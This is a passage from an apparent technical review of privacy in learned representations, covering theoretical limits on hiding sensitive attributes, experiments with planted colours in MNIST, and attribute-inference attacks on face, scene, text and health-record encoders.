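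Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, add a size limit to this problem, maximising I(Y; Z) subject to I(S; Z) = 0 and I(X; Z) ≤ R. An encoder that sends the same message for every input meets both conditions but carries no information about the label. A useful encoder exists only if some shift of probability between inputs changes the mix of labels but not the mix of attribute values. In the digit example, shifting probability from images of 3 to images of 4 does this.

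They also define a critical rate, the smallest R at which the size limit no longer reduces usefulness. Above it, earlier researchers had already reduced the problem to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve exactly. Below it, Zhong and colleagues provide an algorithm and prove that it converges to a solution that small changes do not improve, though this may not be the best overall. The method needs a table of probabilities for a finite set of inputs, so it does not train an encoder for photographs, where nobody knows those probabilities.

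### Zhao's limits on adversaries and on accuracy

Zhao and colleagues prove results about errors, which are easier to relate to a real system than bits. They consider an encoder and an adversary with opposing aims. The encoder minimises

H(Y | Z) − λ · H(S | Z)

so it tries to leave little uncertainty about the label and a lot about the attribute, and λ sets how much the attribute matters. Suppose the best encoder for this aim leaves H* bits of uncertainty about a yes/no attribute. Then any adversary who has only the representation must be wrong with probability at least

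H* / (2 · log₂(6 / H*))

The theorem covers every attack model, whatever its size or training data, but the error rates it guarantees are well below the true ones. If the attribute is a fair coin flip and the encoder hides it perfectly, H* is 1 and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19%, although the true rate would be 50%. If half a bit of uncertainty remains, it guarantees at least 7%, although the best adversary would err between 11% and 25% of the time.

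The theorem is also hard to apply because nobody can compute H* for a neural network. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead used the loss of the best adversary they had trained. A trained adversary's average loss on new data is never below the true uncertainty and may be well above it. Their calculated lower bounds on the error rate could therefore be too high, and a stronger adversary might achieve an error rate below them. The theorem does not cover an adversary with outside information about the attribute.

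Their other main result is a limit on accuracy when a representation hides an attribute. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women repay a loan, and a lender predicts repayment from a representation that reveals nothing about sex. The lender must then predict repayment equally often for men and women. If it predicts repayment for 50% of each group, it is wrong about at least 10% of each group. At any other rate, the two groups' error rates still add up to at least 20 percentage points. If the representation leaks a little, the prediction rates can differ a little between the groups, and the minimum total error shrinks by up to the same amount.

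Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how far the distribution of labels differs between the two groups by the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the best adversary's advantage, A, is no more than d², the error rates in the two groups satisfy

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ ½ · (d − √A)²

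The proof uses the same reasoning as the loan example. The true labels differ between the groups by d. The predictions can't differ more than the representations do, because the representation is the classifier's only input. The rest of the difference has to appear as errors.

For the lender, the formula gives a minimum of only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 20 from the simple count. The count's minimum is at least as high as the formula's for every yes/no task, so the theorem is more useful for showing that the trade-off exists than for estimating its size. When the label is equally common in both groups, d is zero and the formula implies no loss of accuracy. That agrees with the digit-only encoder, which hides an independent colour without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to encoders that must also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly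 to fool the model, and prove that this aim also conflicts with hiding an attribute.

### Hiding everything except the label

Designers of split inference have sometimes suggested that a representation could contain only what the task needs, which is a stronger promise than hiding one attribute. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each program only the access its job requires. Stadler and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this promise and proved that, under one assumption, it conflicts with usefulness.

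Under the most literal definition of a representation that reveals only the task label, an adversary who sees the representation has an inference gain of at most γ bits over the majority baseline for every other attribute. Such a representation provably can't carry more than γ bits about the label either. But this definition is too strict, because an attribute that almost always agrees with the label still counts as "other than the label", and any useful representation reveals it.

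The definition also ignores fundamental leakage, which no useful system can avoid. In the LFWA+ collection of face photographs, the label "Attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "Male", so someone who learns only whether a model called a face attractive can guess the person's sex more accurately. If both labels were evenly split, this correlation would raise the accuracy from 50% to about 65%. The increase in the actual data was small, but users who agreed to a rating of attractiveness may not expect to reveal their sex. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a provider would have to list every attribute correlated with the task to inform its users properly, which is impossible, and they suggest testing the most sensitive ones.

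Their final definition excludes this leakage by using the label-only baseline. It requires that

Pr[correct guess from Z and Y] ÷ Pr[correct guess from Y] ≤ 2^γ

for every attribute, including ones that depend partly on chance. A value of γ near zero means that the server learns no more from the representation than it would from the correct answer.

Their Theorem 2 shows that this weaker requirement doesn't help if every label has nonzero probability for every input. A representation that meets the definition with parameter γ still carries at most γ bits about the label, measured as either mutual information or inference gain on the task. At γ = 0, the representation must be independent of the input.

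The proof uses maximal leakage, the largest inference gain that a representation gives on any attribute. For a deterministic encoder, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different representations it can produce. An adversary who knows the label can rule out inputs that could not have that label, which would normally reduce the maximal leakage. Under the assumption, they can't rule out any, so the maximal leakage is the same with or without the label. Information about the label reaches the representation only through the input, so usefulness can't exceed maximal leakage, which the definition caps at γ.

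### What the guaranteed leak consists of

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but it may be a strange one that nobody cares about. The following example uses the construction in Stadler and colleagues' proof. Suppose there are only ten images, one of each digit, all equally likely. Annotators label an image correctly 99.1% of the time and give it each of the nine wrong labels 0.1% of the time. The encoder sends the digit shown in the image.

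An attribute could consist of the digit shown and, whenever the annotator's label is correct, a random number from 1 to 991. For any given label, this attribute has 1,000 possible values, each with a probability of 0.1%, so an adversary who knows only the label guesses it correctly 0.1% of the time. An adversary who also has the representation knows which digit the image shows. That digit is the whole attribute when the label is wrong, so they only have to guess the random number when the label is correct. Overall, they succeed 1% of the time.

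That is ten times as often, so the inference gain is 3.32 bits, equal to all the information the representation contains about the digit. The increase comes entirely from the 0.9% of images with a wrong label, where the representation reveals what the image actually shows. The representation reveals only 0.10 bits about the image beyond the label when measured by mutual information.

If the annotators never made a mistake, the gain would be zero. Stadler and colleagues prove in their Corollary 1 that perfect hiding is possible whenever the input determines the label, because the encoder can send only the label. An error rate of under 1% is therefore enough to raise the guaranteed leakage from zero to 3.32 bits. Handwritten digits are close to the error-free case. The theorem may formally apply to them, since an annotator could always make a mistake, but it gives little reason to think that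 a digit classifier must reveal anything of interest.

The assumption is more realistic for judgements on which annotators disagree, such as whether a face is smiling or attractive. Even there, the theorem does not imply that race or age must leak, because the encoder could leak only how broad the smile is. Stadler and colleagues accept that the trade-off may be milder when the assumption fails, and they suggest that a definition limited to attributes an adversary could efficiently identify might be less restrictive. The theorem refutes the promise that a representation can contain "nothing else", but finding out whether a particular sensitive attribute leaks requires an experiment.

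### Comparison with local differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people by adding calibrated noise to data or results. In the local version, each user's device adds the noise before sending anything. An encoder satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if no representation is more than 2^ε times as likely for one input as for another. Stadler and colleagues prove that such an encoder also meets their definition of least-privilege learning with γ = ε. They conclude that, contrary to some researchers' hopes, least-privilege learning can't give similar protection with less damage to accuracy, because the same number caps usefulness in both cases.

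That conclusion seems too strong. The two conditions share a cap, but an encoder can come much closer to it under the weaker one. Suppose there are ten equally likely digits and the parameter ε is 3.32 bits, so that 2^ε is 10. Under local differential privacy, the standard method sends the true digit with probability 10/19, about 53%, and otherwise sends one of the wrong digits at random. An encoder that always sends the true digit meets Stadler and colleagues' definition at the same parameter. It fails local differential privacy at any parameter, because one image can produce a representation that another cannot. Stadler and colleagues describe their measure as much weaker, since it averages over the population while local differential privacy protects against the worst case.

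### Leakage beyond the label for a chosen attribute

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of fundamental leakage to a single attribute that a hospital wants to hide. The hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. Because the two are strongly associated, the diagnosis alone partly reveals whether the patient has a tube.

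He and colleagues measure this with the AUROC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random patient with the attribute than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can get at most 0.5 + |β|/2, where β is the share of patients with a tube who have the diagnosis minus the share of patients without a tube who have it. For example, if 80% of patients with a tube have the diagnosis and 30% of the others do, the maximum is 0.75. An attack with a higher AUROC must be using something in the embedding besides the diagnosis. A lower AUROC doesn't show that the embedding is safe, because an attack can do badly across all patients and still distinguish which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

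A common way to hide an attribute is to transform the embeddings so that both groups have the same average. No attack that uses only a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers can then beat a constant guess, at least by the usual measures of loss. The hospital could equalise the averages of patients with and without a tube across everyone, or separately among patients who have the diagnosis and those who don't. He et al. prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are associated, the hospital can't do both and keep a useful linear signal of the diagnosis.

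To prove this, suppose the hospital has equalised the averages within each diagnosis, so that patients with a collapsed lung have average embedding m₁ and patients without one have average embedding m₀, whether or not they have a tube. In the example above, the overall average is 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ for patients with a tube and 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ for patients without one. These averages differ by 0.5(m₁ − m₀), so they are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear model can't detect the diagnosis.

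A hospital that equalises the averages across everyone must therefore either lose the linear signal of the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues recommend equalising within each diagnosis instead, since the recipients are allowed to learn the diagnosis. This doesn't hide what the diagnosis reveals about the tube. The guarantee also holds only for linear attacks on the data the hospital used to fit the transformation, so a neural network might still detect the tube.

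## Experiments with planted colours and backgrounds

An encoder that stores the background colour and one that drops it can reach the same task loss, so a developer cannot tell from theory alone which one training will produce. To find out, researchers colour each image in a standard set of small pictures, usually MNIST, by a rule they choose. They then train an encoder on some task and attack its representations to recover the colour.

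### Controlling the attribute

When a researcher draws the colour at random, nothing else in the picture predicts it. If an attack on new pictures beats the baseline, the information came from the coloured pixels and passed through the encoder. The researcher can also change one setting, retrain on the same pictures, and attribute a consistent change in leakage to that setting.

The relation between colour and task is adjustable as well. In Biased-MNIST, a dataset that Hyojin Bahng and colleagues introduced in 2020, each digit has its own background colour out of ten. A picture gets its digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. Tartaglione, Gennari and Grangetto (2022), in *Disentangling private classes through regularization*, treat this colour as the private information and ask how much the digit gives away about it. If all ten digits are equally common,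 the answer is

I(Y; S) = log₂ 10 − h(ρ) − (1 − ρ) · log₂ 9

where h(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ.

| Probability of the digit's own colour, ρ | Label-only baseline | What the digit reveals about the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2.54 bits |
| 0.99 | 99% | 3.21 bits |

In the last row, even a perfect attack could hardly beat guessing from the digit alone. Researchers therefore often train on pictures with a high ρ and test at ρ = 0.1, where the digit doesn't help predict the attribute and the label-only baseline falls to 10%.

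*Learning Not to Learn*, a 2018 paper on networks that pick up misleading clues, gives each digit a mean colour and draws the actual colour at random around that mean. The wider the spread, the less one can infer about the digit from its colour. The training sets range from a variance of 0.02, where colour is the strongest clue, to 0.05, where it is the weakest.

### Charging the encoder for every bit

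Atashin and colleagues tested whether an encoder leaks less about colour when its training limits how much it stores about the whole picture. They coloured the 70,000 MNIST digits red, green or blue at random, regardless of the digit, and trained the encoder with an information bottleneck. They did not use the colour labels in training.

The encoder has two convolutional layers and a further layer that produces two numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ, for each position in the representation. The device draws the number it sends at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. Training rewards correct digit predictions and charges each position

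½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

multiplied by the weight β. The charge is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, which means the position sends pure noise. A position with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 costs about 2.3 natural units of information, or 3.3 bits. The average total charge is never less than I(X; Z), so pushing it down also tightens the theoretical limit on leakage.

Atashin and colleagues then froze the encoder and gave it to the adversary, who trained a classifier on representations paired with known colours. They repeated the attack with different shares of the dataset as auxiliary data, and used a separate small network to estimate I(S; Z), the leakage in bits.

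They found that raising β reduced the leakage and could do so without lowering accuracy on the digits. They expected the adversary to do little better than random guessing once the encoder had discarded everything except the digit. But they plotted the accuracies as curves and described only the direction of the effects in the text, so the result is stronger evidence that compression helps than it is for any particular level of protection.

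They ran the digit experiment with representations of 8 and 64 numbers. Their clearest statement about size comes from a parallel experiment on face photographs, where a representation of 64 numbers leaked less than one of 128. Length is a crude control, though, because a single noiseless number can encode three colours. An 8-number representation would not have to drop the colour if the training didn't also penalise precision.

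To test the effect of an uneven attribute, they made half of the digits red, a third blue and a sixth green. Compared with an even split, this lowers the entropy of the colour from 1.58 to 1.46 bits and raises the accuracy of always guessing the most common colour from 33.3% to 50%, so a higher attack accuracy need not mean more leakage.

They also reversed the task, so that the encoder had to name one of three colours and the adversary tried to infer one of ten digits. Atashin and colleagues argue that a label with more values forces the encoder to sort pictures into finer groups, which allows more leakage. Naming a colour needs at most 1.58 bits and naming a digit needs 3.32, so by this argument the reversed task should be safer. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of label values, because reversing the task also changes the secret from a colour to a shape, and shapes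 are harder to infer from a few numbers.

Correlation is the factor they controlled least. In the digit experiments, colour and digit were always independent. To test correlated attributes, they used the face photographs, pairing gender with heavy make-up and smiling with a slightly open mouth. A higher β reduced leakage there too, but using a face dataset limits the test to correlations already in the data. Varying ρ on the same digits would have measured the effect of correlation much more cleanly.

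### Penalising leakage about colour directly

A developer who already knows that colour is the secret can add a penalty for leaking it. Razeghi and colleagues did this with the same three colours, the same equal and unequal shares, and representations of 8 and 64 numbers. One of their penalties uses the identity

I(S; Z) = I(X; Z) − H(X | S) + H(X | S, Z)

The middle term is a property of the data, so no encoder can change it. The encoder can reduce the other two, one by storing less about the picture and the other by making the picture easier to rebuild for a decoder that receives both the representation and the true colour. Because the decoder already receives the colour, storing it in the representation adds bits without improving the reconstruction.

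In the previous section's example of ten digits and three colours, the identity gives 3.32 − 3.32 + 0 = 0 bits of leakage for an encoder that stores only the digit. For an encoder that stores both digit and colour, it gives 4.91 − 3.32 + 0, or 1.58 bits if rounding is left until the end.

Their other penalty trains a simulated adversary alongside the encoder and raises the encoder's loss when that adversary succeeds. The identity gives an upper bound on leakage when a network replaces the ideal decoder, whereas the simulated adversary gives a lower bound.

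Razeghi and colleagues had the adversary rebuild the picture from 8 numbers, assuming in turn that the colour was red, green, blue, or nothing in particular. They concluded that the adversary "cannot revise his belief" about the colour, and they reached the same conclusion about the digit when colour was the label and the digit was the secret. They judged the rebuilt pictures by eye, and a classifier newly trained on the representations would have been a harder test, since it could use faint differences that the pictures don't show. The researchers also estimated the leakage in bits with a small trained network, but a low estimate from such a network has the same weakness as a low attack score.

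### Digits on coloured backgrounds

Atashin's and Razeghi's teams coloured the digit. Other researchers coloured the background, which is more like a photograph whose setting is revealing.

*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports attacks on an ordinary digit classifier trained on Biased-MNIST at seven values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.99, with ten runs each. The network has four convolutional layers, and the attack reads the layer just before the output. As ρ rose, digit accuracy fell and the colour became easier to recover, because the network was using the background to guess the digit. But the attack on colour also beat the 10% chance level when ρ was 0.1, so the encoder kept some colour information even when it was useless for the task. This is the most direct evidence here that training on a task does not by itself remove information the task doesn't need.

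In the same experiments, three methods that train a network not to rely on misleading clues left the colour about as readable as in the ordinary network. A classifier can thus give the right digit whatever the background while its representation still reveals the background. A fourth method, which penalises information about the colour during training, brought the attack's accuracy close to 10% and kept the accuracy on digits. The attacker in that test was the same classifier that the encoder had learned to defeat, so a newly trained one might do better.

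Tartaglione and colleagues measured how much the network relies on the background. They trained the same kind of network and tested it on pictures whose colour and digit were unrelated. It named 98.34% of the digits correctly after training with ρ at 0.1, but only 89.10% after training with ρ at 0.99. A penalty that discourages similar representations for different digits on the same background raised accuracy at ρ = 0.99 to 95.01%.

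They also tried an attack that needs no labelled auxiliary data. The attacker compresses the representations to their main directions of variation, groups nearby points with a standard algorithm, and checks whether each group has one background colour. For the network trained at ρ = 0.99, a significant share of the groups matched a colour. With the penalty, the share fell to about 14%. The attacker still has to work out which colour each group stands for, but a handful of known examples would be enough.

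### Photographs behind the digits

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses photographs as backgrounds instead of plain colours. In its short videos, a digit moves across a still photograph from STL-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes.

They trained their encoder without task labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches an encoder to give similar representations to two views of the same scene and dissimilar ones to views of different scenes. One view was a run of video frames and the other was a single later frame. The researchers altered the later frame so that it shared only the properties they chose with the video. If only the digit matched, for example, the background was random and didn't help the encoder recognise the pair. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to read each property from the representation,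 as an attacker would. The table gives accuracies converted from their error rates.

| What the two views had in common | Digit read correctly | Background class read correctly | Average error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 83.2% | 11.4% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background only | 11.4% | 48.3% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position only | 42.1% | 12.4% | 3.95 pixels |
| All three | 11.2% | 43.7% | 16.2 pixels |
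| Network trained directly for the property | 96.6% | 54.7% | 0.93 pixels |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time for both the digit and the background. When the background didn't help with matching, the encoder dropped almost all the information about it that a linear classifier could read. But an encoder that needed only the digit's position still revealed which digit it was 42.1% of the time, an inference gain of about 2 bits over guessing. This is probably because finding a digit involves detecting its strokes, which identify it. An attribute may therefore leak as a by-product of what the encoder must compute, even if the final task doesn't use it.

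When all three properties matched, the encoder kept the background and lost the digit almost entirely. The background alone was enough to match the views, so training did little to make the encoder learn anything else. Embeddings trained without labels may similarly capture a photograph's setting better than its subject.

Even a network trained to recognise these backgrounds reached only 54.7%, so the linear classifier's 48.3% is most of what was achievable. A stronger attack model might have recovered more in the rows where information about the background seems to be missing.

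Contrastive training can also be used to hide a planted colour. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, give most weight to comparisons between pictures with similar attribute values, so that the attribute no longer helps the encoder tell a true pair from a false one. They tested this on digits with background colours chosen at random from the full range of red, green and blue values. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses the same test with 60,000 digits.

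Such colours have no fixed list of values to guess from, so the attack predicts the three colour values and the researchers report its mean squared error. They treat a higher error as less leakage, but this holds only until the error reaches that of the best constant guess. If each colour value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per value. An error above that shows that the attack model is poor and gives no further information about the encoder.

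### Leakage that changes during training

The same network can leak different amounts of information at different points in training. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, measured how much a trained decoder can extract from each layer throughout training. Their measure is the entropy of the attribute minus the decoder's average loss on test data, and it can't exceed the mutual information between the layer and the attribute.

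They borrowed a task from neuroscience. A checkerboard has a mix of red and green squares, and a red target and a green target are placed at random, one on the left and one on the right. The correct answer is the side of the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. The network must work out the main colour to choose a side, but doesn't need it afterwards. Their networks received the proportions and target colours directly as numbers.

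The three-unit last layer of a small network ended up with 1 bit about the side, the maximum possible, and almost nothing about the colour. Earlier layers kept more about the colour. A larger network with ten possible colours gave much the same result, and one with twenty kept a little colour information. But when the researchers first trained the network to name the colour and then switched to the real task, some information about it remained. Developers often start from an encoder that someone else trained for another purpose, and training it on a new task may not erase what it learned from the old one.

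Kleinman and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs. They trained an 18-layer image network to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes of object, as belonging to an even-numbered or odd-numbered class. The grouping was arbitrary, and the network never received the ten class labels. Information about the ten classes still rose in the last layer early in training, then fell around the hundredth pass through the data. The even-or-odd answer reveals 1 of the 3.32 bits about the class, and any useful encoder must reveal that much. Anything more is leakage, so a developer who stops training early could release an encoder that leaks more than it would have after longer training.

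### How far results about colour carry over

Even in digit images, results with coloured digits don't reliably carry over to coloured backgrounds. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) compares training methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on colour. One method was among the best on coloured digits but did badly on coloured backgrounds. A possible cause, according to *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020), is that colour on the digit overlaps with the shape the network has to recognise, whereas a background is separate from it.

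Networks also learn colour unusually fast. *EnD* (2021) describes digit classifiers trained on coloured backgrounds with ρ at 0.995. They reached nearly 100% accuracy on pictures with the same pairing of colour and digit within the first few passes through the data, before they began using the digit's shape. How long they rely on colour depends on how many training pictures break the pairing. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* reports that one method for avoiding the shortcut reached 88.1% accuracy on unbiased pictures when 99% of the training pictures had the paired colour, but only 22.6% when 99.9% did. A training set of 60,000 would have about 600 exceptions in the first case and about 60 in the second.

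Colour is easy to attack for a related reason. Averaging all the pixels of a picture largely preserves its background colour, but doing the same to a face destroys nearly everything that identifies the person. An encoder that leaks a background colour might therefore still hide a subtle attribute.

MNIST is also easy to compress. Telling ten digits apart takes 3.32 bits, and their shapes are simple enough for a short, noisy representation to preserve them. Telling 10,000 people apart takes 13.3 bits, and an encoder may store far more than that to recognise them in different poses and light. A secret attribute of one or two bits fits easily into that excess. The finding that a higher β does not reduce accuracy may therefore be partly due to the simplicity of the digits.

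Researchers could narrow this gap by planting fainter attributes. Raising ρ changes how well the colour predicts the digit but not how visible the colour is. Gradually fading the background towards grey, with everything else fixed, would show how strong a signal must be for an attack to recover it.

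## Experiments on faces, scenes, text and health records

Attributes such as race, identity and age are subtler than a colour added by experimenters, and their links to the task occur naturally. Song and Shmatikov tested whether models overlearn such attributes by training ordinary models on seven natural datasets and attacking them.

### Seven tasks, seven attributes

Song and Shmatikov used 80% of each dataset to train a model and the rest to test it. The adversary's auxiliary data was half the size of the training set. They attacked the last fully connected layer, which outputs 64 numbers in the image models and 32 in the health model.

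| Data | Task | Attribute | Majority baseline | Attack accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records of 55,000 patients | Is a mortality index above zero? | Age, in nine ranges | 16.00% | 32.52% | 1.0 bits |
| 23,000 faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 0.5 bits |
| 74,000 photos of 500 people (FaceScrub) | Gender | Identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 4.6 bits |
| 73,000 scenes (Places365) | Indoors or outdoors? | Type of scene, out of 365 | 1.37% | 31.03% | 4.5 bits |
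| 46,000 tweets by 151 people | Author's age | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 2.5 bits |
| 39,000 Yelp reviews by 137 people | Score from 1 to 5 | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 1.1 bits |
| 60,000 photos of 2,000 people (PIPA) | Identity | Do two heads come from the same photo? | 68.50% | 87.95% | 0.4 bits |

The attack beat the majority baseline on all seven datasets. The FaceScrub result is the most striking, because a gender classifier's answer contains at most one bit, yet the attack used the classifier's last layer to pick the right person out of 500 a third of the time. The attack can only name people in the auxiliary data, so a real adversary would need labelled photos of the person they are looking for.

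Two of the seven results are weaker evidence about what an encoder learns from its task. The convolutional layers of the Places365 and PIPA models came from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those encoders may have learned about scene types from ImageNet rather than from the indoor/outdoor task. In PIPA, the attribute isn't a property of a person, and the attack may have just compared the lighting in the two crops.

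### How much the task label gives away

Song and Shmatikov say that their attributes are not correlated with the task labels. They support this with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and report 0.044 for gender and identity. But identity determines gender, so the value should be 1. The formula is

V = √(φ² ÷ (k − 1))

where φ² is the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of examples, and k is the number of label values or attribute values, whichever is smaller. For gender and identity, φ² is 1 and k is 2. Using the larger number instead gives 1/√499 = 0.045 for the 500 identities and 1/√364 = 0.052 for the 365 scene types, almost exactly the published figures. The paper therefore probably understates the associations, and its results need checking against the label-only baseline.

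The check is simple for a yes/no task. Someone who knows the label makes one best guess for each of its two values, and neither guess can be right more often than the majority baseline. Knowing the label can therefore at most double that baseline. For identity the limit is 2.84%, so an attack that is right 33.65% of the time gains at least 3.6 bits over someone who knows only the gender. For scene types the limit is 2.74% and the gain at least 3.5 bits. (With 365 equally common types, the majority baseline should be 0.27%, not 1.37%, so the true gain may be larger.)

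Doubling gives no useful limit for race, where the majority baseline is already 42.52%, but the association does. If the published value of 0.035 has the same error, the correct value for five races is 0.07, which can raise the accuracy of a guess by at most 3.5 percentage points, to about 46%. The attack reached 62.18%, so most of its advantage came from the representation.

The health result is the least certain, because the task label could account for a good part of the attack's success. The label records whether a patient's mortality index is above zero, and older patients tend to have a higher index, with a corrected association of about 0.42. Knowing the label could raise the accuracy of guessing a patient's age range from 16% to at most 32%, and the attack reached 32.52%. The real label-only baseline must be lower than 32%, because reaching 32% would require one age range in which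 every patient had an index above zero and an equally large one in which nobody did.

An author's age is also fixed, or nearly so. If the tweets fall into five age groups, the baseline is at most 34.65%, a little below the attack's 38.46%. It would be that high only if every age group had an author as prolific as the most prolific one overall, so here too the actual baseline is probably much lower.

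### Training on faces of one race

A model might encode race because race varies in its training data and helps it classify gender. Song and Shmatikov tested this by training gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then inferring race from the representations of new faces of four races. The adversary's auxiliary data included all four races.

The attack predicted race correctly 61.95% of the time when the classifier was trained only on White faces, 61.99% for only Black faces, 60.85% for only Asian faces and 60.81% for only Indian faces. Training on all races gave 62.18%. The attack beats the majority baseline of 42.52%, and it also beats the baseline for these four races alone, which is probably nearer 45% because the collection includes a small "Other" group.

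An encoder can produce representations that reveal race even if everyone in its training data is of the same race. Features that help tell men from women, such as the shape of the face or the contrast between skin and hair, also differ between racial groups. A developer therefore can't prevent the leak by leaving a group out of the training data. Censoring wouldn't help either, because it needs training examples with different values of the attribute.

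### Why encoders learn more than the task needs

Song and Shmatikov also looked for where in the network this happens. They trained one network for the original task and another to predict the sensitive attribute, and compared their layers using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate it, a researcher passes the same inputs through both networks and puts the outputs of the two layers into tables X and Y, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. Then

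CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their outputs are uncorrelated.

The lower layers of the two networks became very similar early in training. A network that learns gender and one that learns race both start by detecting much the same simple features. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers of the gender and identity networks were similar, which makes sense because a network that recognises people has to separate men from women.

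They suggest that the cause is complexity in the training data. Earlier theory had found that large networks learn simple solutions when each class contains few distinct kinds of example. A gender classifier trained on many people sees many kinds of face within each class, so it may learn general features that are also useful for other tasks. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on photos of 50 people and another on the same number of photos of 500 people. The representations of the 500-person classifier had moved further from their random starting point.

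That fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because a representation can change a lot without becoming more revealing. Attacking both classifiers would have been a more direct test. An untrained network would also have been a useful comparison. Even random layers pass on a lot of information about their input, so some apparent overlearning may be a failure to discard that information.

Their retraining experiment suggests that discarding too little information only partly explains why these attributes can be recovered. On FaceScrub, the retrained gender classifier identified people 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than a network trained from scratch, so learning gender had taught the network something useful for identifying people. For race, the advantage was smaller, between 0.25 and 4.7 points.

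### Encoders trained without labels

Many current encoders learn from unlabelled data, often by contrastive learning. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, He and Zhang (2021) compared such encoders with supervised ones of the same design. They used three sets of scene images and, again, UTKFace, with gender as the task and race as the attribute to infer.

With ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the attack inferred race with 70.1% accuracy from the contrastive encoder and 42.2% from the supervised one. Always guessing the most common race would give 42.1%. The supervised model was slightly better at the task itself, with 87.5% accuracy on gender compared with 85.8%. In most cases, the attack did better on a contrastive encoder with 10% of the auxiliary data than on a supervised encoder with all of it.

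The likely explanation is that a contrastive encoder has to tell every image apart from every other, so any visible feature may be useful to it, whereas a supervised encoder needs only the features that predict its label. But some of the difference may come from the additional training data, because He and Zhang first trained the contrastive encoders on 100,000 extra unlabelled images and trained the supervised ones from scratch.

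The supervised result also conflicts with that of Song and Shmatikov, who inferred race with 62% accuracy from a supervised gender classifier on the same collection of faces. He and Zhang's network was much larger, and their adversary learned from representations of the encoder's own training images. A network that has fitted those images closely may represent them differently from new ones, so an attack model trained on them may not work on the new ones. The two studies disagree on whether a gender classifier reveals race, which is a good reason not to generalise from a single encoder.

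Contrastive encoders do not always leak more than other kinds. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports attacks on five encoders for brain scans. The balanced accuracy of inferring a patient's sex was lowest for the two contrastive encoders, at 0.68 and 0.70 on one collection of scans and 0.69 and 0.78 on another. Attacks on the most revealing encoder reached 0.91 and 0.95 on the same two collections. The encoders differ in training data, design and training method, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

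### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks process an image in small local patches, while transformers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from distant parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, trained both kinds to classify gender in CelebA and then tried to infer race. They paired networks of similar size and trained them all with the same settings.

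| Network | Type | Attack accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.685 | 0.375 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 0.731 | 0.553 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.629 | 0.426 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 0.737 | 0.554 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design features borrowed from transformers | 0.720 | 0.547 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the attack's F1 scores for each race, which account for both false alarms and misses. An attack with high accuracy and low macro-F1, like the one on ResNet-50, probably predicts the most common race most of the time. The gap between the two kinds of network is therefore clearer in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

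Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, and partly blame attention. But ConvNeXt-T has no attention layers and leaked nearly as much as the transformers, so attention can't be the main cause of leakage in attribute inference. Their evidence that attention contributes comes from a different attack, which reconstructs training images from the updates a model sends during training.

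The result also has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier on only 5,000 photos, and it identified gender in new photos with about 65% accuracy, which is poor for such an easy task. A comparison of encoders that have barely learned their task may not hold for ones that have learned it well. CelebA's 40 standard labels also don't include race, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain in their description of the data where the race labels came from.

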